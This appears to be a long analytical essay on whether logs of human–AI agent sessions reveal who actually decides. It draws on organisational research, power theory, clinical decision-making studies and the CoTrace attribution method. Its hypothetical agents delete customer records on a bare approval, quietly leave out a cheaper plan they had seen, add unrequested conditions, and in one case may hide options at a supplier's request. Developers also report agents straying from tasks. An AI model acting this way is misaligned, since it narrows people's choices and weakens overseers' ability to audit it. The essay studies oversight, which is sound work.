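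A permission prompt imposes this rule, so each session produces a series of timestamped commitments, even if people made up their minds at other times. Like the minutes of the board meeting, Farid's approval came after the decision, though by one week rather than six months. An auditor who assumes that people decide at the prompts would make the mistake that Langley and colleagues describe.

The argument is limited, though, because it may be easy to establish who allowed an action even when it is impossible to establish when the idea became a decision. A new car model emerges from thousands of actions, but a single command deleted Tom's customer records, and he let it run.

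### An experiment in an operating theatre

*How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues, 2025) combines conversation analysis with an experiment, a method workplace researchers rarely use. The researchers filmed medical teams with and without a computerised diagnostic aid to compare how they reached a diagnosis.

Sixteen teams at a German teaching hospital took part, each made up of an anaesthesiologist and an anaesthetic nurse. The researchers excluded one team that had piloted the study and another whose patient manikin had malfunctioned. They randomly assigned seven of the remaining teams to use the aid and seven to work without it. In a full-scale simulated operating theatre, each team took over an anaesthetised "patient" while two people working for the researchers played the surgeons. Two minutes later, the patient's heart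 rate rose and the oxygen level fell. The patient had malignant hyperthermia, a rare reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs in people with a genetic defect. It can become life-threatening within minutes, but its early signs fit many other conditions. The scenario ended when the team ordered dantrolene, the drug that treats it.

The aid, called Cassandra, was a touchscreen above the patient. When someone entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen showed it with the six most likely alternatives. Each diagnosis had a row of symptom boxes, and a box turned green when its symptom was present. The team could confirm or change any box. In this prototype, a researcher in the next room imitated the automatic detection of symptoms by hand, so the experiment tested the effect of such a display, not the quality of an AI system's diagnoses.

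Without Cassandra, anaesthesiologists often phoned a senior physician early on. In five of six teams, the call didn't change the diagnosis, because the anaesthesiologist had already chosen one and used the call to explain why. In the call that Wolf and colleagues transcribe, the anaesthesiologist named the suspected diagnosis within seconds, and the senior physician could speak only once the anaesthesiologist had run out of things to say. The nurse heard only one side of the call. The senior physician came close to just ratifying the diagnosis, though a phone record would make the call look like senior oversight.

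Most teams with Cassandra consulted the screen first and phoned later, mainly to report the diagnosis and ask for more staff. The nurses took a much larger part, and both team members tended to go through the symptoms aloud in the order on the screen, pointing as they went. All seven of these teams ordered an arterial blood gas test, which makes the diagnosis more reliable, whereas many teams without Cassandra settled on a diagnosis before they had the test. Nurses in the Cassandra teams rated their workload lower on average (7.7) than the other nurses did (10.7). The anaesthesiologists' ratings did not differ significantly.

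The two groups took about the same time to reach the final diagnosis, averaging 545 seconds with Cassandra and 519 without. But the teams without Cassandra often switched off the anaesthetic gas early as a precaution, which was the right thing to do because the gas can trigger the condition. The Cassandra teams switched it off later because they were concentrating on getting the diagnosis right first. Every team reached the same diagnosis, but Cassandra affected who took part, what they checked and when they acted.

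With only seven teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in time. Each team used Cassandra just once, in one type of emergency, and a manikin can't show whether a patient would have done better. The changes in how the teams talked are more convincing, because Wolf and colleagues found them repeatedly in the recordings and printed transcripts of them.

Wolf and colleagues' recordings let us infer much of what a log of Cassandra alone would have missed, although the study did not test this. In one team, the anaesthesiologist was busy preparing an infusion, so the nurse typed in "Malignant Hyperthermia" after the two had talked. A log would contain the entry but not the conversation, and a reader could take the suspicion to be the nurse's own. In another team, the nurse wanted to start treatment, but the anaesthesiologist wondered whether to look into sepsis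 instead. The nurse pointed to the green boxes, counted them aloud and compared the total with the totals for other diagnoses, which finally convinced the anaesthesiologist. The boxes were already green, so this exchange would probably have left no entry in the log.

The log could also make Cassandra look more influential than it was. It would show boxes turning green one after another until the team stopped using the screen, as if the display had persuaded them. But Wolf and colleagues found that the display alone never convinced a team. All of them had suspected malignant hyperthermia for some time because of the patient's vital signs, the drugs in the notes and the blood test. The log would also leave out the phone calls and when somebody switched off the gas, and seven of the 14 teams would have no log.

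### Checking outside the agent's window

A developer working with an agent may be alone at a desk, so probably fewer glances go unrecorded than in an operating theatre. But much of the oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe happens away from the agent. They divide oversight into four forms: setting limits before the task, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

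Somebody who never appears in the session may set its limits. One developer had to ask another team to set up the agent he used, and thought that this team had probably chosen the model as well. Planning can also start outside the session. Another developer writes specifications, has an agent explain them and research the problem, and questions it until there is enough context. A last agent then summarises all this and writes the prompt that launches the coding agent. In the coding agent's log, that prompt would look like a person's instruction. The person's questions, which may have shaped it a great deal, are in the logs of other sessions.

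Corrections can disappear in a similar way. One interviewee found that redirecting an agent after it had gone wrong seldom worked, so he would stop it, improve his prompt and start again. An auditor with only the second session would see a good first prompt and no disagreement.

The developers said the most about reviewing the result. Some open a diff tool, which shows what has changed in each file, and go through the changes as they would with a colleague's code. Others run tests. One gives the same prompt to two different agents and is more confident if their answers are similar. He also asks an agent to describe how data moves through the code, then copies the description into a separate tool that draws it as a diagram. The developer who approves every line does so because people in meetings, outside the session, make decisions that depend on him knowing exactly how the code works.

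This supports the view that a log starts too late and leaves out too much, but it doesn't always support the claim that a human shaped the decision, because much of the checking outside the log was superficial. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent where they knew little. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". Evidence that he read the code would show that he tried to examine it, but perhaps not that he could have caught a serious fault.

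Suchman's argument also counts against relying on the plan. She was writing about people, and an agent may follow a written plan more closely than a person would. But some of the interviewed developers complained that agents strayed from the task or did things nobody had asked for, so a person who shaped the plan may not have shaped everything that followed.

In the interviews, developers may have described their habits as more orderly than they are, as Garfinkel's jurors suggest. Dhanorkar and colleagues also asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and they acknowledge that these questions influenced the four forms they found. For software already in commercial use, the developers mostly gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less. People who leave an agent running for hours might check its work differently.

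### What a typical log omits

Even a full-text log of a session usually lacks the following, although some of it may survive elsewhere.

| Missing from the session log | Where it may survive |
|---|---|
| Talk with colleagues, in person or by phone | Minutes, chat messages, people's memories |
| Gestures and glances | Video of the room |
| Reading and testing in other programs | Screen recordings, test records |
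| Questions to a second agent | That agent's log |
| Who set the rules and limits, and why | Earlier versions of the settings, with names and dates |
| Specifications and notes from before the session | The documents' edit histories |
| Corrections made by stopping and starting again | The log of the abandoned session |
| Whose opinion the person at the keyboard typed | Interviews with the people involved |
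| Doubts and alternatives that nobody mentioned | Memory, if anywhere |
| Whether a person understood what they read | Their later questions and explanations |

A duty to keep logs would help with few of these unless it covered more than the agent's own session.

A defender of logs could answer that an agent can't overhear a meeting. Whatever the staff of Farid's college agreed could affect the agent's proposal only once somebody put it into a message, setting or file that the agent could read. People have to write down most of what they want from an agent, which they don't have to do with colleagues. The staff's minimum of six was in the enrolment list, and an auditor could check the list's edit history to find out who had added the figure and when. So agent work leaves more in writing than a meeting does, but an auditor has to look at the documents as well as the messages to find it.

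This answer works well for instructions, limits and amendments, which have to reach the agent to have any effect, but not for informed acceptance. Suppose nobody had written the minimum down, and the agent had come up with six by itself. Farid would still have recognised the plan as the one his colleagues had agreed to, and would have refused a plan to cancel classes of 15. The meeting would have affected what he was willing to accept, but its only trace in the log would be "Yes, go ahead".

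Screen recordings would fill some of the gaps, particularly by showing work in other windows, such as Anneke opening the order history before she clicked "Yes". But interpreting them takes a lot of work. Wolf and colleagues had three cameras, sound and a recording of Cassandra's screen. They transcribed episodes of 20 to 80 seconds, then discussed examples in five group sessions, each with at least one anaesthesiologist to explain the medicine. An organisation might do this after a serious incident or for a small sample of approvals, but hardly for thousands. A recording also can't show whether somebody understood the file on the screen, and a long pause without typing doesn't establish that they reviewed it carefully. Some people would probably work differently if they knew their employer was recording them.

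Brief interviews could uncover some of what recordings miss, such as a conversation in the corridor or the name of the person who first suggested the idea. But Langley and colleagues cite Schwenk (1985), who suggested that people interviewed about past decisions may remember them as more logical and sequential than they were. An interviewer can reduce this problem by asking soon afterwards, and by asking what the person did rather than why they decided. Someone can check the answers to "Whom did you speak to?" and "What did you open?" against messages and recordings, whereas asking "Why did you approve it?" invites the kind of account Garfinkel heard from the jurors.

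Even all of this would miss the thoughts people keep to themselves. Wolf and colleagues suspected that the teams without Cassandra had silently considered other diagnoses, but neither the cameras nor the other people in the room could detect this. If Anneke had done her check in her head, no recording would distinguish her from Tom. An interview might, but only if the auditor believed her.

More evidence may not help when a decision formed gradually among several people. If every staff meeting were on video, an auditor could establish who first mentioned small classes, who wrote the figure in the enrolment list and who approved the cancellation. The auditor might still find no point at which the college decided, because the staff may have come to agree over time.

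## The view that whoever sets the options decides

It may be impossible to say when Farid's college decided to cancel its small classes, but one can often find out who drew up the choices. On this view, whoever drew them up largely made the decision, even if somebody else picked from them.

Political scientists had a similar argument around 1960 about whether they could work out who ran American towns from a record of decisions.

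### Whose proposals prevail

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl examined whether a small elite ran New Haven, Connecticut, by choosing important issues and looking at whose preferences won. He proposed a "rough test" of influence, quoted in Bachrach and Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962), that counts how often someone starts a policy against opposition, vetoes policies others started, or starts a policy nobody opposes. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that New Haven had no ruling elite.

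An auditor could apply this test almost unchanged to interaction logs. Ruth has influence because she vetoed the agent's first plan, and Tom's agent has influence because it started a deletion that nobody opposed. An auditor already learns more from this than from the approval event.

Bachrach and Baratz thought the test missed half of what power is. People also exercise power when they sustain values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up, and when this succeeds completely, no decision on a specific issue will reveal it. They found an example in Dahl's material. The mayor of New Haven, Richard Lee, dealt with a citizens' commission that never started or vetoed a proposal, and Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. But Dahl also noted that Lee was very good at estimating what the commission would support. *Two Faces of Power* points out that the record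 would look the same if the commission were so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it might object to.

A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz gave a more general version. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members will like, and they all pass, that doesn't show that the president has power over Congress.

This complicates the view that the proposer decides. Ruth's agent might get every request approved because it asks for nothing her standing rules forbid, while Tom's might because he isn't reading the requests. Both logs would contain only approvals, but Ruth has set the limits of what her agent can propose, so it matters who limits the options as well as who lists them.

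### What stays off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for situations in which prevailing values, accepted rules and existing power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. (Stevanovic uses "non-decision" differently, for a proposal that somebody makes and everybody then drops.) Their example comes from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small rural town, which the study called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances. But they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that people outside their profession held the leading posts, so they kept quiet, and nobody ever refused them anything.

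Users of agents may do something similar. A person who learns that an agent handles a certain kind of request badly may stop making it, and the later logs will then contain neither the request nor a refusal.

Bachrach and Baratz accept the objection that nobody can observe a decision that didn't happen, but reply that a researcher can observe the grievance and the customs that keep people from raising it. In Springdale, for example, the administrators could have told an interviewer what they wanted.

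Steven Lukes extended the argument in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He thought the most effective power might prevent people from having the grievance at all, by affecting what they believe and want. The administrators would then have nothing to tell the interviewer. If Farid spent a year with an agent that proposed to cancel every small class, he might come to see small classes as a waste and begin his next session by asking for the cancellations himself. Both he and anyone reading the log would then think the idea was his.

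Lukes's version is the hardest to test, because without any conflict an observer can't easily distinguish this kind of influence from honest agreement. Dahl had already complained about theories that no evidence can disprove. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to be a ruling elite, a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and then that others stand behind those. An auditor could do the same with agents, tracing a decision from Farid's agent to the developers who trained it, and then to the people who wrote the training texts, without ever having to admit that Farid decided anything.

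### A decision as an assembly of premises

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon offers a more practical way to divide up a decision. In *Administrative Behavior* (1997, first published in 1947), he compares a decision to a manufactured product, where different departments make the parts and somebody assembles them. The parts of a decision are its premises, the facts and values that go into it. When a company launches a product, for example, engineers supply premises about cost, marketing staff estimate how many people will buy it, and lawyers warn about patents. Each of them has influenced the decision, even if a director signs it alone.

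Farid's approval of the cancellations rested on several premises of this sort. He supplied the aim of cutting losses. Whoever typed in the postal enrolments supplied part of the head count. The agent supplied the minimum of six students, except in the version where his colleagues had met the week before and set it themselves. The agent also supplied two less obvious premises: that a small class loses money and that the way to stop a loss is to cancel something. An auditor will get a more useful answer by asking who supplied each premise, and whether anyone checked it, than by asking who decided.

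Simon writes that a person accepts someone's authority when they let that person's decision guide them without examining its merits for themselves. Superiors can accept their subordinates' authority in this way, as when an executive asks a secretary to choose the filing cabinets and accepts the recommendation without looking into it. By this definition, Tom accepted his agent's authority when he clicked "Yes", although he kept the deontic authority, the right to say no.

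Simon's work also gives a good reason not to treat every missing option as something taken from the user. At any moment people could physically do a huge number of things, and deciding means narrowing them down to one. He also thought computers had made human attention scarcer, since they produce far more information than anyone has time to read. Farid uses an agent partly because he doesn't want to read forty plans. Somebody has to leave out thirty-seven of them, so an auditor needs a way to tell which omissions matter.

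### Three plans and a missing fourth

In another version of Farid's session, the agent reads the enrolment list, the timetable and the lease on the college's building. It then offers three plans: cancel the five small classes, merge them into two larger ones, or run them every other week. It recommends merging. Farid asks which classes would share a teacher, rejects cancellation because some students need the classes for work, and accepts the merger on condition that the sign-language class stays separate. The agent then carries out the merger as he specified.

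But the contract includes a surcharge for rooms in use after seven in the evening. If the classes started an hour earlier, the college would save more than under any of the three plans and could keep all five classes otherwise unchanged. The agent had opened both the contract and the timetable but never mentioned this option.

A turn-by-turn reading of this log would correctly credit Farid with access, agreement and commitment, and with shaping the outcome through his condition. But it would miss the step between opening the contract and sending the message, when the agent narrowed everything it might have proposed to three plans. That step isn't a turn that Farid could respond to, so the proof procedure can't be applied to it. The log contains the call that opened the contract and the message that listed the plans, but only a reader who already had the fourth plan in mind would notice that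 it was missing.

Details that nobody asked for are a different problem. When the agent wrote to the students about the merger, it gave them until Friday to object and offered unhappy students credit towards next term instead of a refund. Farid had requested neither. An agent can add many requirements like these in a single step. A full-text log will contain all of them, but as wording inside a tool call rather than as proposals. A careful reader can find them by asking who wanted each detail, but can't find the fourth plan by studying the wording.

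Bachrach and Baratz's idea of authority, which they took from Carl Friedrich, fits this case better than their idea of power. Power in their sense requires a conflict of values and a threat of sanctions, and the agent can't threaten Farid with anything. People comply with an authority because they believe it could give good reasons if asked. If it couldn't, Friedrich called the authority "false". Farid probably assumed that the agent had good reasons for offering these three plans. If he had asked, the agent would almost certainly have given some reasons, so an auditor would need to compare its answer with the contract.

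The agent needn't have intended anything either. *Two Faces of Power* allows that people can dominate a town without knowing it, because nobody has seriously challenged them. But the cause of an omission still matters to an auditor. A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), argued that Bachrach and Baratz had not separated covert control from a more general bias in how things work. The agent might have left out the earlier start because its supplier had an arrangement with the landlord and told it not to propose changes to room hire. Or it might have done so because cancelling and merging are the usual advice in the texts it learned from. In the first case somebody has misled the college and can be made to stop, while in the second there may be nobody to blame and the omission will probably recur with other agents.

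The missing plan at least avoids Dahl's complaint about theories that nothing could refute. The plan is specific, the agent had the information to propose it, and someone can ask Farid whether he would have preferred it. A claim that the agent "controlled the agenda" deserves little weight until someone can show these three things.

### Doctors who leave the choice to the patient

The closest recorded evidence comes from medical consultations, where doctors often set out the options and then tell the patient to choose. Landmark and colleagues (2015) studied hospital consultations in which patients could have either an invasive or a non-invasive treatment. The doctors often presented the options in a way that favoured one, but left the final decision to the patient. Many patients tried to hand the decision back. Some said they knew nothing about the subject, and others agreed only "if you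 think so".

Toerien found the same pattern in British neurology and calls it deontic inversion. Each party gives up the right to decide and tries to confer it on the other. Some clinicians do this to let a patient make a choice that others might think unwise, or to mark a decision as not really medical, rather than to get their way. Toerien suggests that the pattern arises because people may have to justify a decision on more than one basis, such as what would help the illness and what would suit the patient's life. Because this problem is so common, she expects to find deontic inversion well outside medicine.

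An earlier study, *When neurologists solicit patients' treatment preferences* (Toerien, 2023), shows in more detail how a choice can favour one option. It draws on 223 consultations that Toerien's team recorded at two British neuroscience centres. The team coded 623 points at which a decision about treatment, tests or referral arose, and found 149 turns in which a neurologist explicitly invited the patient's view. Neurologists were far more likely to recommend something than to offer a choice.

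In one consultation, a neurologist offers a woman with possible multiple sclerosis two ways of dealing with her symptoms: a short course of steroids or a referral to a specialist. She says little more than "mhm", as patients usually do until somebody asks what they think. Instead of asking, he recommends the steroids because she has mentioned trouble with stairs. When she stays silent, he concedes that the treatment isn't essential, but then brings up the stairs again. She replies that she just feels some tingling, that she always carries heavy bags because she works in security and keeps horses, and that her symptoms aren't stopping her from doing anything. He starts what sounds like a request for her view, but breaks off and recommends steroids again, this time as "a wee trial".

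She seemed to want no treatment for the time being, which was not one of the two options he had listed. It came up only after his recommendation had met with silence. She therefore had to argue for it herself, to a specialist, by playing down her symptoms.

Doctors sometimes present options unevenly through how they word the condition for choosing each one. In a Norwegian teaching hospital, Landmark and colleagues (2017) heard clinicians introduce the treatment they favoured with "If you have a bit of patience and could wait", and the alternative with "If you are very impatient then". Patients could choose the alternative only by accepting that they were impatient. Asking for the patient's preference before recommending anything avoids this problem, though Toerien found that it had others.

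Doctors can also get a patient to accept a premise before they propose anything. Land, Parry and Seymour (2017), in *Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health-care encounters*, reviewed 28 conversation-analytic publications and concluded that patients have limited opportunities to influence decisions. In one extract, an orthopaedic surgeon remarks that "the right one" isn't so bad at the moment, and the patient agrees, adding "knock on wood". Surgeons made cheerful remarks like this before recommending against an operation. By the time the recommendation came, the patient had agreed to part of the reasoning behind it, much as Farid didn't question the minimum of six when the agent reported it among the facts.

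The person with the final say may decide little. They can pick one of the options they are shown or refuse them all, but having the final say doesn't tell them what other options exist, and they can hand the choice back to the agent. If the agent asks Farid which plan he would like and he types "whichever you think is best", the agent will choose one and ask permission to carry it out, and the approval event will record that Farid accepted it.

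These studies also support the turn-by-turn view to some extent, because analysts found the tilt by reading transcripts closely. Land and colleagues acknowledge that this method is limited, because they treat decisions as internal and accessible to researchers only through what people say and visibly do. A treatment that the doctor never mentioned and the patient had never heard of would leave no trace in either.

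### Power that nobody mentions

Researchers who study recorded talk have argued about whether they may explain it by power that the participants never mention or react to. Emanuel Schegloff, one of the founders of conversation analysis, argues in *Whose Text?* (1997) that analysts should start with the participants' own understandings of the conversation, which have "a prima facie claim to being privileged" because they determine the course it takes. According to Billig's summary in *Whose terms?*, Schegloff's main complaint was that critical theorists claimed to know how power works in talk without studying how talk works.

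Billig disputes the claim that conversation analysts use the participants' terms while other analysts impose their own. The coding of Farid's first session gives Billig some support, since it labels Farid's "Yes, go ahead" as commitment without evaluation, a description Farid would never use. Margaret Wetherell, who also took part in the exchange, wanted analysts to consider both the turns and the wider ways of talking that people draw on.

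Kwon, Clarke and Wodak (2009) try to connect the two levels in *Organizational decision-making, discourse, and power*. Over a long period, they recorded the meetings of a multinational company's senior managers, and also interviewed and observed them. In one extract, a frustrated manager called Bradley asks whether they have been stalling on "Building B" because of a debate they now have to repeat. A reader with only that transcript can tell that he is annoyed, but not who won the debate last time or who benefits from the delay. Kwon and colleagues therefore read each passage against four layers of context: the surrounding text, related texts such as minutes and interviews, the immediate setting, and the wider history. For Farid's session, these would be the log itself; the enrolment list and the records of other sessions; the college's rules about who may change a timetable; and how the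 agent's developers trained it.

They also separate power exercised within a discussion from power over who and what gets into it. Farid had plenty of power within the discussion, where he questioned the three plans and set a condition, but the missing fourth plan is a matter of what got into the discussion in the first place.

People at work talk about power constantly, which gives ethnomethodologists a good reply to the charge that they ignore it. Whittle, Housley and colleagues (2014), in *Power, Politics and Organizational Communication*, analysed talk from the strategy meetings of a company that sold branded goods, including audio recordings of ten meetings that each lasted three to five hours. The managers themselves brought up the power and politics of their big customers and of their own head office, and this reasoning influenced major decisions. Users of agents also bring up power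 when they type "the governors will never agree to that", and an agent does something similar if it says it left out fees because it isn't allowed to change them.

This reply works for constraints that somebody in the session knows about. The managers could discuss a demanding customer because they knew they had one. Farid can't mention a surcharge he has never heard of, and an agent that doesn't connect the surcharge with the timetable won't mention it either. Schegloff's rule is sensible for describing what Farid and the agent did in each turn, and it would stop an analyst from finding domination in every list. An auditor has to go beyond the rule, but should bring evidence from outside the log and not just a general suspicion of agents.

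### What can be learned about the options

A full-text log shows the order of the options a person saw, which one the agent recommended, and whether it described them evenly or listed three advantages for its favourite and a drawback for each of the others. Conditions attached to an option deserve particular attention, because "if you're happy to lose some students" can discourage a person from choosing it, as can the clinicians' "if you are very impatient". This evidence doesn't establish that Farid chose the merger because of how the agent presented it, since he might have chosen it from a balanced list.

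Defaults are harder to see because a default takes effect when the person says nothing. An auditor can find many of them, including the Friday deadline, by comparing what Farid asked for with the full text of what the agent did. The supplier's documentation or the history of the college's settings may then show whether someone chose the default or the agent made it up for this task.

Alternatives that somebody raised and then dropped usually appear in the log too. If Farid had asked early on whether the rooms were too expensive, and the agent had answered with enrolment figures, the log would show where the fourth plan began and where it was dropped. Files that the agent opened but never used in its proposals are a weaker clue, because agents open many files that turn out not to matter. An unused contract is still worth reading when the problem is money.

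The auditor needs another source for alternatives that nobody raised. A colleague who knows the college could write a list before seeing the agent's. Giving the same request to a second agent is quicker but less reliable, because two agents that learned from similar texts may leave out the same plan. The auditor then has to decide whether the omission mattered, and asking Farid only partly helps. Once he has heard about the surcharge, he will probably say that he would have moved the classes. He may be right, but he will be answering with the knowledge of how much money the move would have saved.

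Changes in what Farid wants would take the longest to trace. The college's timetables and minutes from before it had an agent might show how he used to handle small classes. If he used to move or advertise them and now cancels them, the agent may have influenced him, but so may a cut in the college's budget.

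## The view that contributions can be counted across many logs

Finding out whether a year with an agent had changed how Farid handles small classes would require reading every session he held that year. Nobody could do this at the pace of the study of the toy robot Cozmo, which examined a single minute of video. Counting loses the detail of each session, but it can cover all of them. Suppose the agent supplied a tenth of the conditions in Farid's January plans and half of those in his December plans. A count would show this change, which a reader of any single log would miss.

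Researchers who count contributions across many logs mostly use language models to label them, because people are too slow and expensive. The researchers have to decide what counts as a contribution and how much weight to give each one.

### How CoTrace divides up the credit

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, one of the most detailed methods of this kind. CoTrace treats a goal as a pair, g = (o, R). The outcome o is what the conversation is meant to produce, such as a one-day itinerary for New York. R is the set of requirements, the smallest conditions checkable with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch".

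A language model first splits each message into actions. A request for papers on a certain topic from certain conferences would count as two actions. The model then labels each action's role as "shaper" if it proposes or changes what is wanted, "executor" if it carries something out, and "other" if it does neither. It also sorts the outcomes into broad "parent" goals and narrower "child" goals.

A second model then lists the requirements for each outcome and notes which action created, revised or deleted each one. Its instructions limit the list to binding requirements and exclude advice, one-off decisions and anything introduced with "ideally" or "maybe".

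The next step is to score influence. For each requirement, the software compares the turn that created it with all earlier turns and keeps those that are similar enough in meaning by a numerical measure. The model scores each action in those turns by whether it affected the requirement directly (4 or 5 points), indirectly (1 to 3) or not at all (0). Direct influence means working on the requirement itself, for example by asking for it or tightening it. Indirect influence means providing something that later led somebody to it. Actions in the turn where the requirement first appeared get 5 points automatically.

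The last step is addition. The contribution of speaker p, in role ρ, to requirement r is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r),

where the sum covers every action a that speaker p performed in role ρ, and I(a → r) is the number of points that the action got for that requirement. Adding up the results for all the requirements gives each speaker's total for the outcome.

### Farid's score

In one version of Farid's session, he keeps the sign-language class. If the agent then announced that students had until Friday to object, CoTrace might produce the following points, which are invented but follow its rules.

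| Action | Role | Losses must fall | Sign-language class must stay | Objections must arrive by Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid asks the agent to cut losses | Shaper | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent lists five small classes | Executor | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The agent proposes cancelling them | Shaper | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Farid agrees, but keeps the sign-language class | Shaper | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The agent sets the Friday deadline | Shaper | 0 | 0 | 5 |

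For the sign-language requirement, Farid has 5 points as a shaper, and the agent has 3 as a shaper and 2 as an executor. Across all three requirements, Farid has 5 + 5 = 10 shaping points and the agent has 3 + 5 = 8. His share of the shaping is therefore 10/18, or 56%.

That figure is sensitive to how the model divides a turn into actions. Farid also gave a reason for his condition. If the model treated the condition and the reason as separate actions and called both shaping, each would get 5 points, because they are in the turn that created the requirement. Farid would then have 15 points out of 23, or 65%, without having done anything more.

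Adding up contributions also gives a deadline for objections the same weight as the survival of a class. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which describes a way of reporting how people and AI systems reached a research result together, avoids an overall "AI share" because a correction to a concept, thousands of generated lines of code and an author's final acceptance have no common unit. Its reports list the contributions of both people and AI systems, with the decisive quotation for each, without adding them up.

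For an auditor, the missing columns are a bigger problem than the weights. The table would probably omit the cancellation of the other four classes, because it is a one-off decision. It might also omit the minimum of six students, since the agent reported it among the facts and never said that a class must have six. A bare "yes" creates no requirement, so Anneke would get no more credit for her careful approval than Tom would for his click.

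### What 638 conversations showed

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations between people and chatbots from several companies. All were in English, had at least eight messages, and involved programming, data analysis, writing or planning. Across the four kinds of task, people supplied 75 to 89% of the shaping, and the models supplied 96 to 99% of the execution.

The models' share of influence grew as the goals became more specific. They rarely influenced the parent goals, had more influence on the child goals, and had the most on individual requirements. This fits Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, in which people made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. In data analysis, the models eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Many of the models' requirements covered things that users seldom specify, such as technical constraints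 and correctness checks.

So "the human set the direction" may be true of nearly every conversation, and an auditor may still learn little from it. In Farid's case, the request to cut losses on evening classes set the direction, but it could have been met by cancelling the classes, merging them or moving them an hour earlier.

More surprisingly, agents that could act by themselves introduced a smaller share of the requirements than chatbots did. In records of people working with these agents, the agents introduced 5% of the requirements in writing tasks, 6% in data analysis and 18% in planning, compared with 33%, 47% and 38% for the chatbots. Kim and colleagues then ran simulations in which the only difference was whether the assistant had to send a message before each tool call. Assistants that had to send one contributed directly to 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for those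 that did not have to.

Kim and colleagues take this to mean that agents show less initiative in shaping goals, even though they act more independently. I doubt an auditor should read it that way, because CoTrace counts a goal only if somebody states it, and an agent that works silently states fewer goals. Tom's agent might have picked two years as the cut-off and built it into the deletion command without saying so. Its shaping score could then be lower than if it had announced the cut-off, even though Tom would have had less chance to object.

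### Influence without a proposal

CoTrace is probably most useful for its treatment of indirect influence, because a record of proposals and approvals omits it. Kim and colleagues sorted the examples they found into four kinds.

The first is underspecified intent, where one party gives a broad aim or hints at a preference and the other makes it definite. Farid's agent did this when it turned "cut the losses" into a plan to cancel classes. In artefact-triggered elaboration, seeing a draft, a file or other material prompts someone to think of a new requirement. Farid might have remembered the sign-language students only when he saw their class on the list. Problem-triggered revision begins with a fault or complication, such as an error message that leads a user to ask for a backup. The last kind, interactional steering, covers moves that invite the other party to contribute, such as offering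 three options or asking for a recommendation.

The researchers sorted 60 randomly chosen requirements by hand to see how common the four kinds were. Of the 30 that users had created, 18 were reactions to an artefact or other material. Of the 30 that assistants had created, 14 came from vague aims or preferences and 11 from steering. Only one of the 60 followed from a problem, and seven did not clearly fit any of the four kinds. The sample is too small for exact percentages, but users appeared to tend to react to something the assistant had shown them, while assistants filled in what users had left open.

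Researchers tested how much difference that openness makes by having language models play both the user and the assistant in writing, planning and data-analysis tasks, with 96 sessions in each condition. In the ordinary condition, the assistant contributed 30.65% of the requirements. When the researchers told the simulated user to be unsure of its preferences, to hedge and to reveal only one thing at a time, the assistant's share rose to 69.64%. When they told the user to steer now and then with open questions or invitations to continue, it rose to 51.47%.

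In one vague session, the user suggested that two topics in navigation theory "might be relevant to include" in a review of earlier research. The assistant then set several rules for the review that the user had not asked for, including that it had to be a single flowing narrative without subheadings.

Real people may not behave like a model that has been told to be vague. They might, for example, object to the missing subheadings. But the direction of the effect is very plausible, since somebody has to fill in what the user leaves open. Auditors can therefore use how much the first instruction left undecided as a quick warning sign, before they look at any approvals.

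A larger share for the assistant isn't necessarily bad. In the simulations, the number of requirements that emerged in a session had almost no relation to the quality of the result (a correlation of −0.002). The assistants also don't seem to have favoured their own ideas. The final outputs met 75.1% of the assistants' requirements and 62.7% of the users', but assistants often stated a requirement and fulfilled it in the same turn. Without those cases, their figure was 61.5%.

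### Showing people the count

Ten students used a chatbot to plan a day out for visiting parents, then rated how much they and the chatbot had contributed. They rated the contributions again after looking at CoTrace's analysis of their own conversation. On a five-point scale, their ratings of their own part in carrying out the goal fell by 1.8 points on average, and no student raised this rating.

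The questionnaire's example of carrying out the goal was "determining where to go or not to go", which many people would call deciding. The students' ratings for shaping the goal, which meant setting constraints, preferences and criteria, moved in both directions but changed little on average. They rated their own part 0.2 points higher and the chatbot's 0.4 points lower. The students still believed they had set the criteria, but many now thought they had done much less of the choosing.

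One student reported agreeing with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions", which gave the paper its title. Another, who had used the chatbot's plan as a template and picked from its options, complained that the analysis had missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". This is a real gap, because CoTrace is built to detect additions to a request, such as "near the hotel", but comparing six restaurants and taking the fourth may involve more thought.

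The students may also have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The study had no comparison group, so it can't distinguish this from a better understanding of what had happened. Some students might have changed their minds just as much after seeing a wrong analysis that looked equally precise.

Two other people played teaching assistants and judged how much two students had relied on a chatbot for an assignment. They found the analysis quicker to use than the full logs. After seeing it, they changed three of their four ratings but none of the marks. One gave the first student zero because the chatbot had done the work, and the other left the same student's mark at 100.

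They disagreed about what students may hand over to a chatbot, and a better count would not have settled the disagreement. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) makes the same point about work in general. A trace of contributions can't show whether a contribution was legitimate, whether it should reduce a professional's credit, or who is responsible if it causes harm. Those answers depend on the obligations of the setting, so the shop would still need to know who was supposed to check Tom's deletion.

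### One label for a whole conversation

CoTrace at least keeps the requirements separate. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives each conversation a single label in order to cover far more conversations. It covers 249,834 from two weeks of April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic ran the classification, and the researchers saw only totals and summaries of groups of conversations, to protect users' privacy.

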